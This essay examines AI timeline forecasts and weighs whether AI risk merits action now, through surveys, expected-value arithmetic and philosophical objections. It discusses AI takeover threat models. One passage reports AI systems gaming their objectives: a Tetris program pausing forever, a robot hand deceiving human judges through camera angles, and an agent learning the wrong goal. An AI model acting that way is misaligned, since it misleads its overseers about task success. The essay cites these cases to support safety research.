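# Whether AI Risk Deserves Attention When Nobody Knows How Soon Advanced AI Will Arrive

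## What is uncertain about the arrival of advanced AI

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect on the world. Specialists' estimates differ by decades. In late 2026 some forecasters gave roughly even odds that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task would arrive within about a year, while the typical member of a large expert panel had named 2050 for a similar milestone. Some researchers also think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control, a danger usually called "AI risk". The practical question is whether anyone should act on that risk now, while experts still disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive.

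Some people think it is too early to work on the risks of advanced AI. They argue that nobody can prepare sensibly for a machine of unknown design at an unknown date, so effort should go to the problems that existing systems already cause. Others argue that preparation should start now because it takes years and, with the date unknown, advanced AI may arrive soon. Both sides appeal to the same uncertainty, so it helps to know exactly what is uncertain and by how much.

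### Date, danger and response

People often answer three separate questions at once: when advanced AI will arrive, how dangerous it would be, and what anyone should do about it. Someone who doesn't expect it until 2070, for example, can still think it will be deadly.

In an early survey, two groups of specialists gave similar dates for the arrival of advanced AI but differed threefold on how likely it was to be catastrophic. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the answers of four groups surveyed in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the year by which they thought such a machine was 50 per cent likely to exist. In a separate question, they assumed that it would exist at some point and divided 100 per cent among five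 outcomes, from extremely good to existential catastrophe. The median year was 2048 among people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among members of the Greek association for AI. On average, the conference group put 18 per cent on catastrophe and the Greek group 6 per cent. The samples were small (43 and 26 people), and only a tenth of the Greek members replied, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

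*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, also distinguishes how large people expect AI's effects to be from whether they expect them to be good. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events. The experts expected AI to matter more by 2040 than the public did, and they were also more optimistic. Of the experts, 57.5 per cent predicted a positive overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42 per cent of the public.

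Paying attention to AI risk can mean research, monitoring, preparation by governments, or a choice of career. It does not have to mean halting AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, did call for pausing or substantially slowing development of the most advanced AI systems. Their recommendation depends on claims beyond their forecast, chiefly that AI companies are not on track to make such systems reliably pursue the aims their makers intend, and that China could probably steal the method of training them. A person who doubts those claims can accept the forecast, reject the pause, and still want more people studying the problem.

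### What counts as arrival

A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive means little unless the forecaster defines "advanced AI". The most common term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions of AGI vary so much that some writers avoid the term. "Transformative AI" is instead defined by its effects, as AI able to change civilisation on a large scale.

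The philosopher Toby Ord uses the second term in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). His threshold is AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose it because most plans need to produce results before that point, and any that mature later are likely to be seriously disrupted. Ord thinks "AGI" is still a useful term despite its vagueness. He compares it to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from the valley but which has no clear edge once they are climbing into it. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 already argued that existing systems count as AGI, and Ord, who would set the bar higher, grants that this is debatable.

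People who set a lower bar for AGI tend to expect it sooner. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a milder version in mind. She also thinks that much of the old disagreement about when AGI will arrive has become a disagreement about what will follow. If AI could do all the intellectual work of the world's scientists and engineers in 2028, for example, people would still disagree about how much faster physical technology would advance than it did at the human pace. On one view, AI would improve itself so fast that technologies otherwise centuries away would appear within weeks or months of its becoming vastly superhuman. On a slower view, the same feedback would take some years because factories and chip production would have to be automated too. Cotra suspects that many sceptics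 expect research to speed up modestly at most, which lets them expect AGI in two years without being alarmed.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, likewise splits the belief in imminent superintelligence (AI far beyond the most capable people) into claims about whether AI will automate AI research, what abilities would result, and how quickly the world would change. Someone can accept the first and doubt the other two. Preparation also depends on when we reach what Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, calls the Point of No Return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. It could come before any visible takeover, so a person who waits for dramatic signs in the outside world may wait too long.

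### How to read a forecast

Once the threshold is fixed, a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years instead of naming one. The mode of this probability distribution is the most likely year, and the median is the year by which arrival is as likely as not. The 80 per cent interval runs from the year by which arrival has a 10 per cent chance to the year by which it has a 90 per cent chance. This leaves a 10 per cent chance that arrival comes before the interval and a 10 per cent chance that it comes after.

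For AI, these numbers can lie far apart. Ord illustrates this with a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project held in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then, and the median was 2030. The 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050, so even Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting early arrival, left a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than about 25 years. The curve rises steeply and falls slowly because such AI cannot arrive earlier than now but can arrive almost indefinitely late.

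Ord also divided the forecast by American presidential term, giving 28 per cent to the current term, 35 per cent to the next, 13 per cent to the one after that and 24 per cent to everything later. The next term is the most likely, but a plan built only for it would still be wrong about two times in three. Ord's own distribution, which uses his own threshold for transformative AI, is broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent interval of 3 to 100 years.

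People have already misread a forecast by confusing its mode with its median. In 2025, Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a story of runaway AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while the team was writing, and that they kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely single year and because changing it would have been annoying. Others on the team had later medians, but many readers and journalists took the title for a firm prediction.

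An average misleads in the other direction. Across all of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, the median answer for the year by which advanced AI would have an even chance of arriving was 2040, but the mean was 2081. The mean was later because a few people entered very distant years, which the form accepted up to 5000, and nobody could offset them by entering a year in the past.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

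Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures are out of date. In its November update, his group said that all the contributors now expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has also brought his forecast forward and now expects AGI within two to three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, polled in April and May, expected much slower progress.

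| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would choose them alone over the best human researchers working without AI | Likely during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |
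| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | The same AI researchers as in Lifland and colleagues' forecast | Somewhat under 50 per cent during 2027 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | A commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | If it comes before 2100: median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

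Different definitions explain some of the gap between the top and bottom of this table. The Forecasting Research Institute counts only systems on sale at a reasonable price, which excludes any that a company keeps for its own research. It also asked when more than half of its own panellists would agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after AGI first exists. But definitions don't explain the whole gap. Lifland's group thinks AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks might exist in 2027, and that standard of ability is at least as demanding as the panel's.

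The panel's 2050 date is also conditional on the milestone coming before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 per cent likely. If it does, experts gave a 25 per cent chance that it would come before 2039, 50 per cent before 2050 and 75 per cent before 2065. Multiplying these figures by 0.8 gives rough overall chances of 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 per cent some years after 2050.

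The November revision rests mostly on one report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had accelerated progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration that large by November. They then projected forward in several ways and got dates from early 2027 to the middle of 2028. The agreement among these projections is less impressive than it looks, because much of the evidence comes from within a single company and some of it is staff estimates of their own productivity. Lifland and colleagues published quickly,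 and said that modelling errors were possible but unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

The same group's changing forecasts over the year show how unsettled the subject is. In spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence. The large jump came three months later. Mowshowitz agrees with its direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a real possibility. According to *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called timelines highly uncertain but still thought an AI takeover plausible within six to twelve months.

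### The case for a broad distribution

Many people respond to this spread by choosing a side. Ord argues, for two reasons, that nearly everyone should instead hold broad timelines, meaning a distribution over many possible years.

The arrival date of advanced AI is uncertain partly because informed people continue to disagree about it. To be confident in a narrow range of dates, a person must think it very unlikely that an equally well-informed colleague who gives a different range has the better judgment. But between two equally well-informed people, each should have the better judgment about half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb.

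Ord's second reason is that each expert's own forecast is already wide. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, each forecast when AI could replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. In Epoch AI's collection of leading forecasts from that year, every 80 per cent interval spanned at least 50 years.

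Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert's own forecast each made up roughly half of the total variation in the panel's answers. This figure covers all the panel's questions, so it is only a guide to timelines. To illustrate an even split, suppose two forecasters have average dates of 2030 and 2050, each with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of ten years. The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. Each average is ten years from the midpoint, so the variance between them is also 100. Pooling the two forecasts with equal weight gives a variance of 200 and a standard deviation of about 14 years. Proving which forecaster is right would reduce the standard deviation to 10 years, so completely settling their disagreement would remove less than a third of the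 spread.

Giving every expert equal weight is a weakness, because some may deserve more trust than others, and averaging does not remove an error that most of them share. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026; it had reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median answer for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in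 September 2026.

This is a good reason to move the whole distribution earlier, but a weaker reason to narrow it. The record covers only eighteen months, and most of the forecasting errors concern AI's test performance or revenue. Like Todd, most of the cautious forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Ord's threshold is a change in the world, so success at forecasting test scores only partly carries over to forecasting that change.

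A broad distribution of possible arrival dates does not justify choosing the date one likes best. Ord illustrates this mistake with a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because the experts also consider it credible that it won't.

### How "long timelines" became short

The claim that concern about advanced AI is premature used to rest on how far away the technology seemed. *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (Toner, 2025), an essay in the newsletter *Rising Tide*, describes how much shorter the estimates have become. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with "short timelines" saw a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. They argued that work should begin at once because research, international agreement and better security at AI companies could take decades.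 Their opponents replied that nothing suggested very advanced AI would arrive within about 30 years, and that people should focus on present problems such as bias and surveillance. Toner considers that a perfectly sensible debate for its time. As late as 2016, one author wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036.

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have since changed. Ord's example of a long timeline is Erdil's median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, which was about twenty years away when Erdil gave it. A decade ago, a twenty-year timeline would have been considered borderline short.

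A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* objected that the people whose timelines have shortened are those Toner knows in technology circles. The commenter recalled computational physicists laughing when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them, but added that AI specialists may be just as ignorant of physics as physicists are of AI. The surveys give the objection some support. Müller and Bostrom's respondents already gave a median date of 2040 in 2012 and 2013, and the 29 highly cited AI researchers among them gave 2050, the same year as the experts of 2026. However, the newer question is about a much more capable system, one better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the older question was about one that matches a typical human in most professions.

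Even the slow panel's answers imply about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, on a strict definition. In 2016, a claim of about half that chance by 2036 took 8,500 words to defend. Someone who accepts the panel's figures can no longer call concern premature on the ground that nothing will happen for thirty years. They would need a different premise, such as that useful preparation takes only a few years, or that work done now will not fit the systems that eventually arrive. The sceptics Cotra describes accept that AGI may be close, but expect the world to change slowly after it comes.

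## How small a chance of early arrival is enough

A person can prepare for the early arrival of advanced AI without thinking it likely, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. But some chances are too small to be worth preparing for. The smallest chance worth preparing for depends on how likely a catastrophe would be if advanced AI arrived early, how much a given effort would reduce the danger, and what else people could do with the money.

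### The least anyone has to believe

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell wrote *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* for people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all, and he tried to assume as little as possible. His argument is about superintelligence and goes roughly like this:

- Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later. Nothing makes it impossible in principle, and nobody should count on politics or society to prevent it.
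- Nobody can be confident that it is more than ten years away. A reasonable person should allow at least a 1 per cent chance that it comes within five.
- Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive for long afterwards. Even without sudden leaps in ability, people might gradually lose power to AI systems.
- People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. A 1 per cent chance, within a decade, of technology that humanity might not survive is credible enough to call for urgent investigation and precautions.

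The first three premises are empirical claims about what will happen and how sure anyone can be about it. The last is about how to decide, and a person could accept the others and still think it right to ignore a 1 per cent risk. Chappell often can't tell which kind of premise his opponents reject. New evidence about AI can settle only the empirical disagreement.

The 1 per cent figure is modest. Even the slow expert panel's answers imply about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, though superintelligence would require more than AGI. The premise about survival is less precise. Someone who puts humanity's chance of surviving at 90 per cent is not confident of survival, and perhaps someone who puts it at 99 per cent isn't either. A 1 per cent chance of arrival could therefore mean a 0.1 or 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe. Chappell also deliberately leaves open what precautions to take,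 so his conclusion might require only a few research grants or a national programme, and choosing between them requires some numbers.

### What it would cost to save a life

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI arrives within ten years, and a 10 per cent chance that it kills everyone if it does. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 40 million. This is an average over a 199 in 200 chance that nobody dies and a 1 in 200 chance that everybody does.

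Suppose a 10 billion dollar safety programme removes 1 per cent of that risk, reducing it from 0.5 to 0.495 per cent. It would save an expected 400,000 lives, at 25,000 dollars each. If the chance of arrival is 1 per cent instead of 5, the same programme saves a fifth as many people, at 125,000 dollars each. But if the chance of arrival stays at 5 per cent and the programme removes only 0.001 per cent of the risk, each life saved costs 25 million dollars.

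| Chance of arrival within ten years | Programme removes 1% of the risk | Removes 0.1% | Removes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $6,250 per life | $62,500 | $6.25 million |
| 5% | $25,000 | $250,000 | $25 million |
| 1% | $125,000 | $1.25 million | $125 million |

The chance of arrival varies twentyfold in this table, while the programme's effect varies a thousandfold. It is quite possible for people to disagree that much about the effect, because nobody has measured how much any safety programme reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe. Tractability, meaning how much a risk would fall with extra effort, can therefore matter more than when advanced AI arrives.

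Whether 25,000 dollars is a good price depends on the alternative. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), cites a 2021 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that 5,000 dollars' worth of bed nets could prevent a death from malaria. Governments pay far more. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation valued a life saved at 11.8 million dollars, a figure based on how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death. By the department's standard, the programme that removes 1 per cent of the risk would be worth funding even if the chance of arrival were only about 1 in 10,000. The chance would have to be 25 per cent for the programme to save lives as cheaply as bed nets.

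The department's figure is for American lives, and Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population. If the United States paid for the whole programme and counted only its own citizens, each life saved would cost about 600,000 dollars at a 5 per cent chance of arrival and 3 million dollars at 1 per cent, both still below the limit.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, did a full calculation of this kind for the United States. They considered a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than 400 billion dollars over a decade. They judged that it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Counting only American lives, valuing each at a low 7 million dollars and heavily discounting future benefits, they found the package worth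 646 billion dollars. About 80 per cent of that value would go to Americans already alive.

Most of the money in the package is for biosecurity, and they allow at most $10 billion for AI. On their cautious assumptions, the AI part would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. But their support for the 0.1-point figure rests on judgement. They imagine a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence and find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They can justify the pandemic measures without such a judgement, using the observed frequency of pandemics as bad as COVID-19, but no similar record exists for AI.

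### Do extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence?

An AI researcher who commented on Chappell's post thought even 1 per cent was too high. Superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, the researcher argued, so the chance for any particular decade should start far below 1 per cent and rise only with strong evidence. The researcher saw almost no such evidence, because most of the ideas behind current AI are old and current systems lack the ability to notice what they cannot do and efficiently learn it, which the researcher considered essential. The researcher also pointed out that computing seemed to advance very fast in the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace was writing about Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine, but the first general-purpose electronic computer did not appear until 1945.

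Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade when AI has just surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts think superintelligence could come soon. He thinks nobody could credibly deny that the present would belong on a list, made at the end of history, of the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. He also thinks Lovelace should have considered rapid progress unusually likely in her own time, while remaining about 99 per cent sure that it would soon hit an obstacle.

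Another commenter made a rough calculation, starting from a 25 per cent chance that AGI arrives within a century. Spread evenly, that is 2.5 per cent per decade. Dividing the next decade's share by five, to allow for doubts about current methods, still leaves 0.5 per cent. The commenter admitted that the 25 per cent was a guess, but a person would need to be very sceptical that AGI will arrive within a century to get a negligible chance for the next ten years.

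AI progress in 2026 has badly weakened the claim that there is no evidence for early arrival. The AI researcher dismissed test scores as unrelated to general intelligence. But, as Todd noted, OpenAI has since published an AI solution to a mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize kind, and METR has estimated that AI is speeding up AI research itself. AI's inability to learn might still delay superintelligence for decades. But anyone who puts the chance of arrival within a decade below 1 per cent must be more than 99 per cent sure that this or some other obstacle will last that long.

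The objection can also be about the chance of catastrophe instead of the chance of early arrival. A third commenter guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is 1 in 10 million, and knew of no evidence-based quantitative modelling that suggests otherwise. At that risk, the expected number of deaths is 800, and a 10 billion dollar programme that removed 1 per cent of the risk would cost 1.25 billion dollars per life saved. The commenter is right that this would not justify urgent spending. But if superintelligence has a 1 per cent chance of arriving in that time, the estimate can be correct only if the chance that it then causes extinction within the decade is no more than 1 in 100,000. The lack of models showing a high risk is weak evidence that the chance is that low.

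Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, draws on a 2010 paper in which Ord and others explain why such tiny probabilities are hard to defend. When an argument concludes that a disaster has a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is flawed may be much larger than that probability. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 per cent. The overall risk is then at least 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the original estimate.

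### Studying a technology that does not exist

The AI researcher also argued that even a 1 per cent chance of arrival would not justify safety work, because nobody can study the safety of a machine that doesn't exist or write sensible rules for it. On this view, most current safety research is a sidetrack. The researcher added that the risk isn't neglected, because AI companies, universities and some governments already take it seriously.

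One could reply that existing systems already fail in ways that might recur in more powerful ones. Shulman and Thornley list several examples. One program paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another used camera angles to make human judges believe a robot hand was completing its task. Researchers trained a third system to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system still played competently but kept heading right, so it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. These systems were small and harmless, and lessons from them might not apply to superintelligence. Still, researchers studied the failures before anything dangerous depended on the systems.

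This objection, too, was stronger before 2026. If today's systems are already accelerating AI research, safety researchers can study something much closer to the advanced AI they worry about. Some precautions, such as better security at AI companies, also depend little on how that AI will work.

The remaining objection is a doubt about tractability, and the illustration shows how strong that doubt has to be. With a 5 per cent chance of arrival, a critic who uses the Department of Transportation's standard must believe that 10 billion dollars would remove less than about 0.002 per cent of the risk. A critic who would rather buy bed nets only has to believe that it would remove less than 5 per cent, which someone can easily believe without thinking safety research useless.

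### Pascal's mugging

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks a woman for her wallet and promises to use magical powers to save a thousand lives in return. She doesn't believe him, so he raises the offer to a trillion lives. However small a chance she gives to his telling the truth, he can promise to save enough lives that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it wise to believe in God. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any modest good that is certain.

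Most people find fanaticism absurd, but it is hard to avoid because it follows from maximising expected value if there is no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. One way out is to ignore every probability below some threshold, but philosophers and mathematicians have proposed very different thresholds. Thorstad, in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), mentions 1 in 100,000 from Condorcet, 1 in a million from Borel and 1 in 2 quadrillion from Bradley Monton. Whether a probability falls below the threshold also depends on how someone divides up a choice. One donation might have a negligible chance of preventing a catastrophe even though the whole programme it supports has a substantial chance.

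If advanced AI has a 1 per cent chance of arriving and a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives, a programme that removes 1 per cent of the risk has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That equals Condorcet's threshold and is ten times Borel's. If the chance of arrival is 5 per cent but the programme removes only 0.001 per cent of the risk, its chance of preventing a catastrophe is 1 in 20 million, well below both thresholds. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, point out that nobody calls a cyclist fanatical for wearing a helmet on a 35-mile ride, which carries about a 1 in a million risk of death.

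A 1 per cent estimate is also a different kind of judgement from a one-in-a-billion estimate. A forecaster who makes several hundred predictions at 1 per cent can check whether about one in a hundred comes true. Nobody can build a record like that for one-in-a-billion events, and a mistake in the reasoning is nearly always more likely than the event. Very improbable stories also tend to have equally credible opposites, such as a god who rewards believers and a god who punishes them.

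The comparison with Pascal's mugging also fails when the argument counts only people now alive. The mugger can always raise his offer to offset a small probability, but the number of living people is fixed at about 8 billion, so a small enough chance of arrival rightly defeats the argument. If that chance were one in a billion, the expected number of deaths in the illustration would fall from 40 million to less than one, and the programme would cost more than a trillion dollars per life saved.

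That protection disappears once the argument counts everyone who might ever live. Thorstad quotes a blogger who starts from an estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> possible future people, gives it a 0.01 per cent chance of being right, and still concludes that even the smallest reduction in extinction risk outweighs any help for people today. Chappell defends a more careful version of this reasoning, in which even a 1 per cent chance that the stakes are extremely high makes them high in expectation, unless some equally credible possibility cancels it out. Showing that the stakes are probably low is therefore not enough to refute the argument.

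Thorstad objects that people who argue this way often choose the 1 per cent without giving evidence for it. Countless bold claims about the distant future contradict one another, so most of them must have very low probabilities. And if an argument depends on six independent claims, each with a 1 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is one in a trillion. Chappell replied in the comments that his number was only meant to illustrate how expected value works, and that he had already made an exception for possibilities that cancel out. He is inclined to treat muggers' claims as less probable in proportion to the stakes. If a promise to save a thousand times as many lives is also a thousand times less credible, the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer.

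In the case of AI, some premises meet Thorstad's demand for evidence much better than others. Forecasts and the capabilities of existing systems now give plenty of support for a 1 per cent chance of arrival within a decade. There is much less evidence about how likely catastrophe would be and how much a programme would reduce that likelihood, and people who use numbers for either need to justify them.

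### When high risk makes safety work worth less

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) shows that great danger to humanity can be a reason to spend less on reducing that danger, for anyone who cares mainly about the distant future. People who think the danger is great usually conclude that we should spend more. The paper considers existential risk, which covers human extinction and the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, and for simplicity treats every such catastrophe as extinction.

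Suppose every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries, and if it is 0.1 per cent, the future is worth 999 centuries. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f*, while leaving later risks unchanged, raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting the century itself and the future it makes possible. The expected gain is therefore *fv*, which does not depend on *r*, because a higher risk makes the same proportional cut more likely to prevent extinction this century but shortens the future humanity can expect afterwards.

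The result is worse for pessimists if the reduction is a fixed number of percentage points. Lowering the risk from 20 to 19 per cent is worth a twentieth of a century, while lowering it from 2 to 1 per cent is worth half a century. In one published model, a 250 billion dollar biosecurity programme cost between 31 and 1,600 dollars per year of life saved. When Thorstad allowed for a 20 per cent risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rose to between 12,500 and 625,000 dollars. With a total risk of 1 per cent, the original estimate hardly changed.

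A pessimist can escape this result by arguing that the danger will soon pass. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis: risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the perilous period lasts *N* centuries, the value of reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* becomes

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>*V*<sub>safe</sub>

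where *V*<sub>safe</sub> is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The first term is never worth more than one century, so a very large value has to come from the second. With a 20 per cent risk now, a cut of one tenth is worth about 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent per century. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger will be over after the weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. If it will last all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

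Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far so soon. He sees no sign that humanity will become wise enough in time, and he argues that settling other planets would do little in the near term against engineered diseases or hostile AI. He also rejects an economic argument that societies will make themselves safe by spending more on safety as they grow richer, partly because it treats consumption as the source of danger when the main source is technology.

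But he leaves out the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is the most important possibility for AI risk, because a superintelligence that shared human aims might help prevent wars and defend against new weapons. Making the arrival of AI go well could therefore reduce most later risks too.

Chappell also argues that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. On Thorstad's own figures, the one-tenth cut is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01 per cent per century, compared with a tenth of a century if the danger never falls. A 1 per cent chance of the favourable case raises the expected value to about 1.7 centuries, but a 1 in 100,000 chance adds almost nothing. Thorstad doubts that even 1 in 100,000 is obviously justified, since the hypothesis requires risk to fall by a factor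 of thousands and then stay low for perhaps a million years.

Safety work might be worth doing even without a time of perils. In the illustration with a 5 per cent chance of arrival, the better programme lowers the risk by 0.005 percentage points. If total extinction risk is 20 per cent per century and never falls, this reduction is worth 0.00025 of a century. A century with 10 billion people contains a trillion years of life, so the programme gains 250 million years of life at 40 dollars each. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about 100 dollars per year of life. At a 1 per cent chance of arrival, the programme's cost rises to 200 dollars per year of life, which makes the charities more cost-effective.

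### Counting only people now alive

The cost-per-life illustration and Shulman and Thornley's calculation do not depend on a long future. If an average person has 40 years left, a background extinction risk of 20 per cent per century shortens that by only about 4 per cent. Raising that risk from 0.1 to 20 per cent makes the long-term future about 250 times less valuable but hardly affects people already alive. Thorstad accepts that his argument does little against work whose benefits to people alive today justify its cost.

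These versions have a different problem, because living people also stand to gain a great deal from advanced AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because it would cure ageing and disease. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of its killing everyone was below 97 per cent, though an average doesn't show who gains and who loses. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die, but a patient can refuse surgery, while most people would have no say in the launch.

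Even on Bostrom's assumptions, making AI safer is valuable, because survivors would have far more life ahead of them. But those assumptions weigh against a long delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If successful AI would prevent nearly all of those deaths, postponing it for a year would be worthwhile only if that reduced the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by more than about 0.8 percentage points. In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and often zero when the initial risk is low. Someone who counts only living people therefore has a stronger case for safety work that doesn't delay AI than for a long pause.

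## Acting when the probabilities cannot be trusted

The calculations so far all require at least a rough probability of catastrophe. Some critics argue that no usable probability exists, because every estimate, high or low, rests on too little evidence to guide a government.

Economists call a situation without reliable odds Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk, where people know the odds. A woman who draws a ball from an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls faces a risk. If nobody tells her how many balls of each colour the urn contains, she faces Knightian uncertainty. She could still put the chance of red at 50 per cent, but she would choose that number only because she knew nothing about the mix, and a gambler who had looked inside could profit by betting against her.

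### Why the estimates may be worthless

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), give the best-known statement of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, deriving it from a theory, or showing a good record of earlier forecasts. They argue that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI.

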